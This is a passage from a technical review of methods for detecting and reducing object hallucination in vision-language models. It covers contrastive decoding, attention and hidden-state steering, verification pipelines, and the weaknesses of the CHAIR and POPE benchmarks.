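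With Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, no description lost all its claims, whereas 30% did under ConfLVLM. But only about 12% of the deleted claims were false. False claims become rarer as models improve, so a filter has to sort through more true claims to find them.

Errors in the calibration labels also affect how much the filter deletes. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random, the filter became stricter, and the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that lost every claim rose from 25% to 53.5%. If the errors mostly labeled false claims as true, the filter could become less strict and let more false claims through.

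### Captions that score well by saying little

CHAIR has the same weakness as the conformal guarantee, because it doesn't penalise omissions. Take two captions for the dog photograph, which contains a dog, a table, cups and a bowl:

| Caption | CHAIR_I | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog lies under a table. | 0% | 50% | 0.67 |
| A dog lies under a table with two cups, a bowl and a chair. | 20% | 100% | 0.89 |

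The first caption scores better on CHAIR, and the second scores better on F1. Recall here is the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. Some papers call it "Cover" or "coverage", which is easy to confuse with the share of questions answered.

Methods that reduce hallucination can also remove correct content. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) describes a white-box method that reduced hallucinations but also shortened the average caption from 61.1 to 29.6 words and lowered object recall from 0.78 to 0.70. Because recall fell by only about a tenth while caption length fell by half, much of the removed text probably named no additional objects. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) compared several methods on the AMBER benchmark and found that most of them lowered Cover, the share of an image's annotated objects that a response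 mentions.

But recall can't replace CHAIR. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) points out that wordy models mention more of the expected objects because they write more, so recall alone would make them look less prone to hallucination. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) recommends comparing hallucination rates at equal recall. If the original model also makes no errors up to the point where it has mentioned the dog and the table, a method that produces the first caption does no better than cutting the original model's caption off there.

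For whole answers, the equivalent test pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version. *Dr. No* (2026) reports dual accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the model answers the answerable question and abstains on the unanswerable one. A model that always abstains has a dual accuracy of zero, even though it gets every unanswerable question right.

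## What can steering inside the model do that outside methods cannot?

When a program deletes an invented chair from a finished caption, the error may already have affected the rest of the caption, because the word "chair" was part of the model's input when it wrote every later word. Someone who can intervene while the model is writing can make "bowl" more likely than "chair" before the model writes either. They can change the attention, the hidden states or the scores of the candidate words. Changing the scores requires the least access.

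### Comparing each word with a noisy image

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, start from the same idea as VAP, that text the model still produces when the picture is heavily distorted probably comes from the language prior. The more noise they add to a picture of a black banana, the less likely the model is to call the banana "black" and the more it favours "yellow" and "green".

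Their method, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), computes the next-token probabilities twice at every step, once with the real image and once with a noisy copy. The prompt and the text written so far are the same both times. Each word then gets a new score:

score = (1 + a) · log P(word | real image) − a · log P(word | noisy image)

The strength a is usually 1, and at 0 the method changes nothing. A softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. Suppose the model has written "a dog under a table next to a" and is choosing between two words:

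| Word | Real image | Noisy image | After VCD, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| chair | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| bowl | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.64 |

The score is 2 ln 0.60 − ln 0.80 ≈ −0.80 for "chair" and 2 ln 0.40 − ln 0.20 ≈ −0.22 for "bowl". "Chair" was the more likely word, but it scores lower because the model gives it an even higher probability without a clear view of the picture.

The formula needs a safeguard because it can give a very unlikely word the highest score. Suppose "asteroid" has a probability of 0.0001 with the real image and 0.00000001 with the noisy one. Its score is 0, which is higher than the scores of both sensible words. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of contrastive decoding, the family of methods that compare two sets of word scores. To prevent it, VCD considers only words that have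 at least a tenth of the top word's probability with the real image. In the example, the minimum is 0.06, so "asteroid" is excluded.

### Why the top few probabilities are rarely enough

A grey-box service might return the five most likely tokens at each position. For the real image, that list will often contain all the words VCD has to compare. But VCD also needs those words' probabilities with the noisy image, where other words may rank higher. If "bowl" and "cup" are both missing from the noisy image's list, the user knows only that both are unlikely there and can't tell which VCD would choose.

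The user also has to choose each token the model writes. If each request returns a complete caption, the two captions soon differ, and after that their probabilities apply to different text. The service would have to accept a partial caption and return probabilities for the next token, so that the user could pick one and repeat. A 100-token caption would take 200 requests. On a local copy of the model, VCD only doubles the computing time. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, measured 123 milliseconds per decoding step with VCD and 61 without it.

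Yes-or-no questions are an exception. "Yes" and "no" will probably be on both lists, and the first token gives the answer, so someone with grey-box access can apply VCD with two requests. However, critics dispute VCD's gains on these questions in particular.

### Do better POPE scores mean fewer hallucinations?

Leng and colleagues tested VCD on three open models. The table shows the models' accuracies on the adversarial split of POPE with COCO images. The error counts, calculated from the models' precision and recall, cover 1,500 questions about absent objects and 1,500 about present ones.

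| Model | Accuracy, plain → VCD | Absent objects reported | Present objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.96% → 80.88% | 223 → 323 | 409 → 251 |
| Qwen-VL | 82.26% → 84.26% | 121 → 203 | 411 → 269 |
| InstructBLIP | 75.84% → 79.56% | 410 → 304 | 315 → 309 |

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) attributes contrastive decoding's gains on POPE partly to one-directional shifts in the answers. VCD, for example, raised LLaVA-1.5's share of "yes" answers from 44% to 52%. Accuracy rose, even though the model hallucinated 100 more objects, because it had previously answered "no" too often. Qwen-VL's answers shifted in the same way.

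The paper's other explanation concerns random sampling in Leng and colleagues' baseline, where the model drew each answer at random according to its probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 0.92 and "no" has 0.08, the baseline says "no" 8% of the time. VCD never does, because its safeguard against words like "asteroid" excludes any answer less than a tenth as probable as the top one. This brings VCD close to greedy decoding, which users of an ordinary API can get by setting the temperature to 0, if the service lets them.

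InstructBLIP's results look better because it invented 106 fewer objects and missed slightly fewer real ones. A shift towards "yes" can't explain both improvements, though fewer unlucky draws might explain part of them.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) supports the criticism and extends it to free-form text. It reports that contrastive decoding raises the scores of hallucinated objects as often as it lowers them. Replacing the contrast with random noise left benchmark scores unchanged or improved them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the noisy image reveals the language prior.

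Leng and colleagues also had GPT-4V rate longer answers about 24 images. With VCD, the accuracy ratings rose for all three models, and Qwen-VL's went from 4.76 to 6.69 out of 10. But the baseline again sampled at random, so this doesn't answer the objection. *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) later compared VCD with a baseline that used beam search, which keeps several likely versions of a sentence and picks the best. VCD's CHAIR_S was the same as the baseline's with LLaVA-1.5, at 51.0, and higher with InstructBLIP, at 57.0 against 54.0. The black banana shows that noise can bring out a language prior, but VCD's benchmark results are weak evidence that subtracting that prior removes hallucinations.

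### Letting CLIP vote on the next word

A noisy image reveals only what the model itself would guess. Tamjidi, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models*, bring in outside evidence instead. Their method, TTH, looks at the ten most likely next tokens and uses a dictionary database to find those that name objects. If there are at least two, CLIP scores how well "a photo of chair", "a photo of bowl" and so on match the image. TTH rescales CLIP's scores to the range of the VLM's own scores for these words and combines the two:

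new score = H · CLIP score + (1 − H) · VLM score

H is the entropy of the VLM's probabilities for the object words, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so CLIP has more influence when the VLM is less confident. For example, if the VLM gives "chair" a score of 5 and "bowl" a score of 4, H is about 0.84. If CLIP ranks "bowl" higher, its rescaled scores are 5 for "bowl" and 4 for "chair", and the combined scores are 4.84 for "bowl" and 4.16 for "chair". If the VLM had given "chair" 8, H would be only about 0.13 and "chair" would still score much higher than "bowl", so TTH does little to correct confident mistakes.

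Another drawback of the rescaling is that, with two candidates, the word with the higher CLIP score always gets the top of the range and the other gets the bottom, even if the scores are nearly equal. That could matter because CLIP scores did little to help ConfLVLM find GPT-4o-mini's false claims.

Tamjidi and colleagues report fewer hallucinations with LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2. TTH doesn't use the hidden states and needs only one set of VLM scores, so it could in principle work through a service that returned ten candidates per token and accepted partial answers. The user would still have to send a request for every token.

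### Raising attention to the image

White-box access allows more direct changes. Each layer of the language model contains several attention heads, and each head separately computes how much to draw on every earlier token. PAI increases these heads' attention to image tokens. OPERA detects attention patterns that tend to mark the start of a hallucination, in which the model relies too heavily on a few tokens of its own earlier text. It penalises continuations that show these patterns and can go back to choose a different word.

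In Cheng and colleagues' tests with LLaVA-1.5-7B, PAI lowered CHAIR_S from 52.8 to 39.1, and OPERA lowered it to 44.6. OPERA took seven times as long as ordinary decoding and used about 50% more memory.

Cheng and colleagues object that attention is a poor measure of whether the image influences a word. Suppose the image tokens have a combined weight of 2 and the text tokens 8, so the image gets 20% of the attention. Halving the weight of the text raises the image's share to 33%, although nothing about the image has changed. An attention head can also attend to a table leg and pass on information that makes "chair" more likely, so the amount of attention doesn't show whether the image supports or contradicts the word.

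Their own method, causal route gating, tries to measure that directly. Before the model commits to a word, it does the following:

1. It splits each head's output into a part that comes from image tokens and a part that comes from text tokens. The two parts add up exactly to the original output.
2. It estimates how much each part raises or lowers the log-probability of the word. Measuring this exactly would mean switching off every part in turn and running the model again. The method approximates all the effects from one ordinary pass and one gradient calculation.
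3. It finds heads whose two parts pull in opposite directions, and selects those in which the image has the smallest share of the total effect.
4. It multiplies the text part of these heads by a number between 0 and 1 and leaves the image part alone.

Suppose that, in one head, the image part lowers the log-probability of "chair" by 0.2 and the text part raises it by 0.6. The image's share of the effect is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. If the head is among those selected, the method multiplies its text part by a factor from 0 to 0.5. If instead the image part raises the word's log-probability and the text part lowers it, the factor is between 0.5 and 1.

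With LLaVA-1.5-7B, causal route gating lowered CHAIR_S from 52.8 to 34.2 and CHAIR_I from 15.9 to 11.2. Recall rose from 77.3% to 77.8% and the captions became a little longer, so the lower scores didn't come from leaving things out. With Qwen-VL-Chat, CHAIR_S fell from 50.2 to 32.4.

The POPE results are less convincing. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the adversarial split rose from 78.96% to 84.43%, but the baselines on all three splits are identical to Leng and colleagues' results with random sampling. Cheng and colleagues state that they used greedy decoding unless otherwise specified. If the baseline sampled at random and their method didn't, part of the gain comes from the difference in decoding rather than from the attention heads.

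Their explanation for the gains is also open to doubt. They treat heads where the text promotes a word that the image opposes as the characteristic sign of hallucination. Yet when they adjusted only the opposite kind, where the text opposes a word that the image supports, CHAIR_S still fell to 35.2. Reducing the text's influence in a few heads may help even if those heads didn't cause the hallucination.

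### Adding a direction to the hidden states

Other methods change the hidden states themselves. The basic recipe is to collect hidden states from faithful and hallucinated answers, average each group and subtract one average from the other:

v = average faithful state − average hallucinated state

While the model writes, the user can add this direction to each hidden state h with an adjustable strength a, or remove whatever part of h lies along it:

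adding: h′ = h + a · v

projecting out: h′ = h − (h · v / v · v) · v

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the difference. Suppose the average faithful state is (2, 1) and the average hallucinated state is (1, 3). Then v is (1, −2).

| Hidden state | After adding 0.5 · v | After projecting v out |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1.5, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) |
| (2, 1) | (2.5, 0) | (2, 1) |

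The first state lies between the two averages, and both methods move it away from the hallucinated average. The second is the average faithful state. Projection doesn't change it, because it has no component along v, but addition moves it as far as any other state. Addition can therefore disturb answers that were already correct.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues applied this kind of steering to VLMs with a method called Visual and Textual Intervention (VTI). For the language model, they took 50 images with accurate captions and had a GPT model write hallucinated versions of the captions. They computed the difference between the two captions' last-token hidden states for each pair, then kept the main direction these differences shared.

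VTI uses a different contrast for the vision encoder. In the paper's experiments, about 15% of the encoder's features changed a lot when slight noise was added to an image. Averaging the features over many noisy copies reduced hallucinations, whereas noise without averaging increased them. VTI approximates this averaging without repeating it for every new image. For each of 50 example images, it computes the direction from the image's normal features to their average over 50 randomly masked copies. It then adds the direction common to these examples to every layer of the encoder.

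| Model | POPE accuracy, plain → VTI | CHAIR_S, plain → VTI | CHAIR recall, plain → VTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 79.8% → 86.5% | 51.0 → 35.8 | 75.2% → 76.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 76.3% → 81.8% | 54.0 → 43.4 | 71.1% → 70.1% |

With LLaVA-1.5, steering only the encoder lowered CHAIR_S to 43.2, and steering only the language model lowered it to 41.0. VTI also helped with more than existence errors. On MMHal-Bench, which includes questions about attributes, counts and relations, the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers containing a hallucination fell from 62% to 51%.

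### Learning the direction from altered pictures

*Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (Dastmalchi, An and colleagues, 2026) changes the pictures instead of the captions. Its method, CIPHER, starts from 5,000 COCO images with correct captions. GPT-3.5 adds plausible but false objects to each caption, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, redraws the picture to match while keeping the layout the same. A bunch of grapes might appear on a table. Five versions of each picture make 25,000 altered images.

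The VLM then processes each original image and its altered versions with the same correct caption, so any difference in the hidden states must come from the image. CIPHER finds the main directions of these differences and projects them out of the upper layers as the model generates text. It removes 8 directions for LLaVA-1.5, 32 for mPLUG-Owl2 and 64 for MiniGPT-4.

| Model | CHAIR_S, greedy → CIPHER | CHAIR_I, greedy → CIPHER |
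|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20.4 → 13.1 | 7.1 → 4.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.4 → 18.5 | 12.2 → 8.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 22.9 → 13.6 | 8.6 → 4.9 |

The starting values are much lower than in the VTI table because captions stopped after 64 tokens. CIPHER also used beam search, which on its own lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S to 19.5, so a small part of the gain isn't due to steering. A separate test checked whether captions mentioned selected objects, some present in the image and some absent. If half of the objects were present, as in POPE, the accuracy and precision imply that LLaVA-1.5's recall stayed at about 64%.

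Altering the pictures worked better than altering the captions, which gave a CHAIR_S of 15.2 with LLaVA-1.5. Dastmalchi and colleagues explain this by showing that a simple classifier can tell the hidden states of original and altered pictures apart with 86% to 89% accuracy, compared with 73% to 80% for altered captions. The classifier may partly be detecting traces of the image generator rather than false objects, so the fall in CHAIR is better evidence that the directions are related to hallucination.

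### What the outside user is missing

Outside methods can't closely reproduce some of these effects. In Zhang's experiments with blurred images, the encoder's output often contained visual information that hardly affected the answer. A user with access to the model's internals can try to give that information more weight, while a user without it can crop the image or ask a more specific question but can't control how strongly the model uses what it has already encoded.

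Steering also makes the strength of an intervention easier to adjust. A steering coefficient can go from 0.5 to 0.6, whereas an instruction to be careful can't be made exactly 20% stronger. The intervention can also depend on the risk at each word. For example, *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an internal detector to suppress certain attention heads only when a hallucination seems likely.

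Adding a vector or projecting one out takes hardly any computation. Dastmalchi and colleagues measured 0.70 images per second both for CIPHER and for ordinary greedy decoding, so the projection evidently adds little time. They probably measured CIPHER's speed without beam search, because beam search was slower even with no intervention. Causal route gating is slower, taking 2.27 times the normal time per step.

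But steering adds no new evidence about the picture. Cheng and colleagues don't expect causal route gating to help when the image and text support the same wrong word, or to fix errors in perception, text recognition or multi-step reasoning. If the encoder's output represents a table leg as part of a chair, giving the image more weight could make the hallucination more likely. An object detector or a second VLM might still identify the table leg correctly.

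### Settings and side effects

Every new model needs its own preparation. A direction from LLaVA-1.5 has no meaning in Qwen-VL's hidden states, so the user has to rerun the examples and choose new settings. For example, causal route gating worked best in layers 8 to 19 of LLaVA-1.5 and layers 10 to 24 of Qwen-VL-Chat. Cheng and colleagues found these ranges on POPE's popular split, which they also include in their main results.

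The right steering strength can depend on the task as much as on the model. Liu and colleagues call VTI task-agnostic because it uses the same steering directions for every task, but they vary the strength. For captions, they set it to 0.2 for the encoder and 0.4 for the language model to keep the captions at a similar length. For the other tests, they set both to 0.9.

*Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) found that VTI has a side effect: it changes how readily the model ends its answer. A caption that stops early has less room for false objects, but in Liu and colleagues' test, LLaVA-1.5's captions became only about 8% shorter, and recall rose. Nullu, a projection method that learns its directions from altered captions, changes how often the model uses particular words.

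Steering can also damage abilities that have little to do with hallucination. *Revis* (2026) reports that VTI lowered CHAIR_S from 14 to 9 but also lowered the score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual question answering, from 70.18 to 56.38. A simpler method that added a visual direction broke down rapidly once its strength exceeded 0.5. *Revis* attributes this to overlap between the visual direction and the language prior, so steering along one disturbs the other, and it removes the overlap before steering. The damage would not have shown up in CHAIR alone, so anyone who steers a model should also test it on ordinary questions at the same strength.

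## Which approach works better, and how far can the comparisons be trusted?

R-CoV questions the model about a finished answer, whereas OPERA, VCD and PAI intervene while the model writes. Xie and colleagues compared all four on captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Method | CHAIR_S | F1 | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided model | 52.0 | 73.2 | 16.2 |
| R-CoV | 30.0 | 77.5 | 8.7 |
| PAI | 34.0 | 70.7 | 9.9 |
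| VCD | 46.0 | 74.8 | 14.4 |
| OPERA | 54.0 | 70.7 | 19.8 |

R-CoV has the best score in every column, and Xie and colleagues recommend it for descriptions that have few hallucinations and are still faithful to the picture. They add that the other methods reduce hallucinations but lower F1. That is true of PAI, but VCD's F1 rose, and OPERA didn't reduce hallucinations.

OPERA did much better in Cheng and colleagues' tests with the same model, lowering CHAIR_S by about eight points. Xie and colleagues blame such methods' sensitivity to their settings, so OPERA might have done better here with different settings.

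PAI's results depend heavily on how strongly it raises attention to the image. Wang and Lai quote two results from the PAI paper, in which the unaided model had a CHAIR_S of 46.2. At a strength of 0.4, PAI lowered this to 42.4, with an F1 of 76.9. At 0.6, CHAIR_S fell to 7.8, but F1 also fell, to 62.6. Changing the strength could therefore make PAI score better or worse than R-CoV on CHAIR_S. Linear interpolation between the two settings gives an F1 of about 72 at a CHAIR_S of 30, well below R-CoV's 77.5. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different images, but it also favours R-CoV.

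If precision is 1 − CHAIR_I, the F1 scores imply that R-CoV raised recall from about 65% to 67%. This is puzzling because R-CoV is supposed to only remove objects from captions, so recall should have stayed the same or fallen. Perhaps GPT-3.5 added a few objects when it rewrote the captions, or the F1 calculation counts objects differently.

### Fifteen captions against seventeen

Xie and colleagues don't state how many captions they scored with CHAIR, but it was probably 50. All 16 CHAIR_S results in the paper are even whole numbers. With 50 captions, each caption is worth two points, so every score has to be even. With 100 captions, the chance of 16 even scores would be about 1 in 65,000, and with 500 it would be far smaller.

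If there were 50 captions per method, 17 of PAI's and 15 of R-CoV's contained a false object. Suppose the two methods' results differed on only two captions. Even if the methods were equally good, both of those captions would favor the same method half the time, so R-CoV's lead is almost no evidence that it hallucinates less than PAI.

The evidence that R-CoV improves on the unaided model is much stronger. The number of captions with a false object would have fallen from 26 to 15. If R-CoV introduced no false objects of its own, all 11 captions that changed got better, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 tries.

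R-CoV also did better than no check in a larger test on 500 images. GPT-4o rated the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions at 6.48 out of 10 before correction and 7.48 after. However, the rating prompt always presented the original description first. Xie and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore the order, but swapping the two descriptions for half the images would have been a better safeguard.

The POPE tests used 300 questions per split. For an accuracy of 87%, the 95% margin of error is:

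1.96 · √(0.87 · 0.13 / 300) ≈ 0.038

That is 3.8 points in either direction. The comparison can be more precise when two methods answer the same questions, because only the questions on which they differ matter. Researchers would then have to report how many wrong answers each method corrected and how many correct answers it made wrong. Huang and colleagues point out that evaluations of prompting methods have mostly reported aggregate scores, which show little about which inputs a method harms.

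With LLaVA-1.5, R-CoV's average lead over LogicCheckGPT was five questions out of 900. On the adversarial split, R-CoV scored 88.67%, two questions behind LogicCheckGPT and level with the adapted version of SelfCheckGPT. The experiment can't establish which of the checks is best, but all three did better than the unaided model.

Of the 900 questions, the 450 about present objects may be only 150 questions asked three times. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that the unaided Qwen2.5-VL missed exactly 40 of the 150 present objects in each split, and LLaVA-1.5 missed exactly ten. We would expect these identical counts if all three splits used the same questions about present objects, as they do in the standard version of POPE.

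R-CoV's small gain with Qwen2.5-VL therefore looks weaker. With R-CoV, the model missed between 29 and 33 present objects per split, down from 40. R-CoV thus recovered about nine different objects, but it also added ten reports of absent ones.

### Errors in the answer key

Some of those nine objects may not have been in the pictures. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel the 500 images in the standard COCO version of POPE. They found these problems with the original labels:

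| Original label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Absent, random split | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Absent, popular split | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Absent, adversarial split | 2.2% | 7.3% |

The original labels listed a scooter as a motorcycle and a parsley garnish as broccoli, and they omitted chairs behind a tennis player and a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Ambiguous cases included a teddy bear, which some COCO annotators had counted as a bear. If the same error rates applied to Xie and colleagues' 150 objects labeled as present, about 14 were actually absent and another 21 were unclear.

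These errors favour models that readily answer "yes", since a model that mistakes the scooter for a motorcycle gets a point for it. Correcting the labels moved InternVL2.5-26B, which answered "yes" to 54% of the questions, from first to tenth place among 17 models by average F1. InternVL2.5-78B, which answered "yes" less often, rose from twelfth to second. Most of its apparent misses were due to wrong or ambiguous labels, as it missed 254 of the 1,500 objects originally labelled as present, but only about 78 of 1,180 after the correction.

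The same bias affects comparisons between methods. A check loses a point on POPE for removing a "motorcycle" that is really a scooter, so some of R-CoV's and Woodpecker's apparent deletions of real objects may be correct. Label errors can also change scores by more than the improvements being measured. In Wang and Lai's tests, the same answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B had an F1 of 85.79 on POPE and 90.63 on the corrected version. That difference of 4.84 points is larger than R-CoV's 3.33-point gain in F1 with LLaVA-1.5.

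*DASH* (2025) also found many label errors among the few false positives that current VLMs still produce on POPE, and concluded that the benchmark is saturated. Correcting the labels does little to reduce the saturation, because many of the models Neuhaus and Hein tested correctly classified more than 90% of both present and absent objects. Neuhaus and Hein therefore recommend adding a benchmark with absent objects that are harder to rule out.

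CHAIR has a different problem, because it matches words regardless of their meaning. Wang and Lai found that it counts the colour in "an orange shirt" as a piece of fruit and "tied" as a necktie. It also counts objects in negations, such as "no dog". These mistakes made up nine of the 431 hallucinations that CHAIR counted in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, but 127 of the 440 in Qwen3-VL-8B's. After the strictest version of their method had removed most of Qwen3-VL-8B's false objects, 123 of the 137 hallucinations that CHAIR still counted were mistakes of this kind. Without them, CHAIR_S would have been 2.6 instead of 24.4.

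CHAIR also misses hallucinated objects outside the 80 COCO categories. One caption by Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned a small appliance that might be "a coffee maker or toaster". When Wang and Lai's method rejected the toaster, the model wrote "blender" instead. None of the three was in the picture, but CHAIR counts only the toaster as an error because coffee makers and blenders aren't COCO categories.

A test on 500 images from AMBER, which has a fixed word list, measured how often one hallucinated object replaces another. Claude Opus 5.5 judged every noun without knowing which method had produced the caption. Checking only the objects on the official list removed all the hallucinations on that list, but hallucinations outside it rose from 153 to 210. The total therefore fell by only about a third, from 312 to 210, although the official score would have been perfect. When the method checked a much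 larger vocabulary, the total fell to nine, but the captions also lost 24% of the real objects. A user who only deletes claims from a finished caption avoids the substitutions, but should still check objects outside the standard lists.

### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

R-CoV's gains on POPE were much smaller for better models:

| Base model | Gain in POPE accuracy | Share of POPE errors removed | CHAIR_S | GPT-4o's accuracy rating |
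|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 34.4 points | 73% | 88 → 64 | 4.78 → 6.91 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 7.4 points | 35% | 46 → 34 | 5.69 → 7.24 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.6 points | 35% | 52 → 30 | 6.48 → 7.48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.8 points | 13% | 42 → 30 | 8.35 → 8.76 |

A better model has fewer errors to correct, so its accuracy can't rise as far. But R-CoV also removed a smaller share of Qwen2.5-VL's errors than of the other models'. On the 60 existence questions in MME, it increased the number of correct answers by one for LLaVA-1.5 and by two for Qwen2.5-VL, leaving each with one error. Results like these can't distinguish a very good method from a moderately good one.

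The trend is less clear for captions. Qwen2.5-VL's CHAIR_S fell by 12 points, as much as MiniGPT-4's. That drop probably amounts to six captions out of 50, which is too few to support firm conclusions about differences between models.

Newer models still hallucinate in long descriptions. With CHAIR's miscounts corrected, 46.0% of Qwen3-VL-8B's captions in Wang and Lai's tests contained at least one false object, compared with 49.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Only 7.2% of the objects Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned were false, compared with 13.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B (corrected CHAIR_I), but its captions were more than three times as long.

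In Wang and Lai's tests, asking about each object worked better with the newer Qwen3-VL-8B than with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Rejecting the roughly 20% of objects with the lowest probability of "yes" removed 73% of Qwen3-VL-8B's hallucinated objects and 52% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's. The shrinking gains on POPE may therefore be due as much to the limits of that benchmark as to those of the methods.

All of these results are for open models and still images. The largest model Xie and colleagues tested has 13 billion parameters, and the largest Wang and Lai tested has 9 billion. The gains may therefore not carry over to current commercial models, let alone to video or audio.

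### How does steering hidden states compare?

None of R-CoV's three rivals changes hidden states, but CAS, a method introduced in *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026), does. According to figures Wang and Lai collected, CAS lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_S from 57.6 to 18.8 (a 67% reduction) and its CHAIR_I from 17.8 to 9.2 (48%). R-CoV's reductions were 42% and 46%. CAS therefore looks much better than R-CoV on whole captions but only about as good per object. CAS may have made the model mention fewer objects, which would lower CHAIR_S more than CHAIR_I, but Wang and Lai list no comparable F1 score to check this.

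CAS and R-CoV also started from different baselines. In the papers that Wang and Lai compare, the CHAIR_S of LLaVA-1.5-7B without any mitigation method ranges from 46.2 to 57.6. For Qwen3-VL-8B, one paper reports 24.8, while Wang and Lai measured 57.8. The choice of images, the prompt and the maximum caption length can all affect these scores. Comparing percentage reductions helps, but it doesn't make the tests equivalent, because false objects may be easier or harder to remove from short captions than from long ones.

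Even results in the same table may come from different experiments. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) compares its steering method with several others, including VTI, for which it reports a CHAIR_S of 35.8 and a recall of 76.8%. The original VTI paper reports the same figures, so either a new test reproduced them exactly or the table repeats the published numbers.

Wang and Lai's own experiments provide a fairer comparison, though it concerns ways of detecting false objects rather than steering. For every object, one version used the model's probability of answering "yes" to a direct question. Another used a small classifier, which they call a scorer, that reads the hidden states as the model writes the word. A third combined the two. All three then went back and continued without any rejected object. The table shows results for 500 images with a target of rejecting 20% of the objects, without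 CHAIR's miscounts:

| Model and evidence | False objects left | Real objects lost |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, unaided | 422 | 0 |
| Hidden states | 216 | 90 |
| Direct question | 204 | 76 |
| Both | 177 | 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, unaided | 313 | 0 |
| Hidden states | 121 | 89 |
| Direct question | 84 | 58 |
| Both | 67 | 47 |

Asking the model did better than reading its hidden states, and using both did best. The hidden-state scorer was at a disadvantage because it learned without labelled examples. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, a similar classifier trained on labelled objects did about as well as the direct question, with an AUROC of about 0.92 averaged over COCO and AMBER. Hidden states can add useful information, but the model's answer already contains most of their information about whether an object is there. A black-box user can't reproduce the direct-question version exactly because it needs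 the probability of "yes" and control over text generation.

### Spotting false objects by their position

Chen and colleagues at Princeton compared detectors on captions of 5,000 COCO images by six open VLMs. Two detectors use token probabilities and five use the model's internals. As a baseline, they used nothing but how late in the caption a word first appears. These are the AUROC values:

| What the detector uses | Average of six models | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
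|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word | 0.703 | 0.722 | 0.665 | 0.654 |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 0.719 | 0.736 | 0.685 | 0.673 |
| Similarity of word and image vectors (CL) | 0.732 | 0.823 | 0.674 | 0.539 |
| Prediction of the word from image vectors alone (IC) | 0.762 | 0.748 | 0.691 | 0.698 |
| Similarity to the prompt's last token and image patches (GLSim) | 0.795 | 0.828 | 0.647 | 0.802 |
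| Attention to earlier caption words (PAS) | 0.812 | 0.834 | 0.771 | 0.749 |
| Attention to the image (SVAR) | 0.813 | 0.814 | 0.793 | 0.762 |
| Position of the word | 0.797 | 0.832 | 0.739 | 0.722 |

Word position, which can be read from the text alone, beat three of the five internal detectors on average. It was weaker on the newer models, where the best internal detector led by 5 to 8 points. But the best detector varied by model: GLSim was the best for Gemma-4-E4B and the worst for Qwen3-VL-8B. Choosing an internal detector by its published average could therefore easily give worse results than using word position.

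Some internal detectors' scores may reflect little more than an object's position in the caption. Chen and colleagues tested this on objects mentioned in a caption's fifth sentence or later by removing every sentence before the mention. This moved each object closer to the start, but it also removed information. As a control, they replaced the earlier sentences with uninformative text, which kept the object in roughly the same place. Comparing the two, they estimate that with LLaVA-1.5-13B, position alone accounts for about 20% of the drop in CL's score, 67% of GLSim's, 93% of SVAR's and 98% of PAS's.

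They also gave the detectors the original captions with a blank grey image. A detector that relies on the image should then do no better than chance. The token-probability detectors and IC fell to chance or below, but SVAR and PAS kept most of their accuracy. This is especially surprising for SVAR, which is supposed to measure how much attention goes from a word to the image.

A detector that relies on position works only while the model describes things in the usual order. When the researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to start with the smallest and least obvious things, SVAR and PAS fell close to chance, while IC, CL and GLSim declined less. A user with black-box access can still start by checking the objects mentioned last in an ordinary description, but position isn't a reliable guide if the prompt changes the order.

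Internal detectors have an advantage on language-based errors, where their AUPRC with LLaVA-1.5-13B was 0.12 to 0.24 higher than that of the token-probability detectors. On errors that depended on the image, the token-probability detectors matched the best internal detector and beat some of the others by up to 0.11.

The two kinds of detector also catch different errors. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to combine word position with all five internal detectors, and it reached an AUPRC of 0.66. Adding the two token-probability scores raised this to 0.71. Training required 5,000 images with labelled objects.

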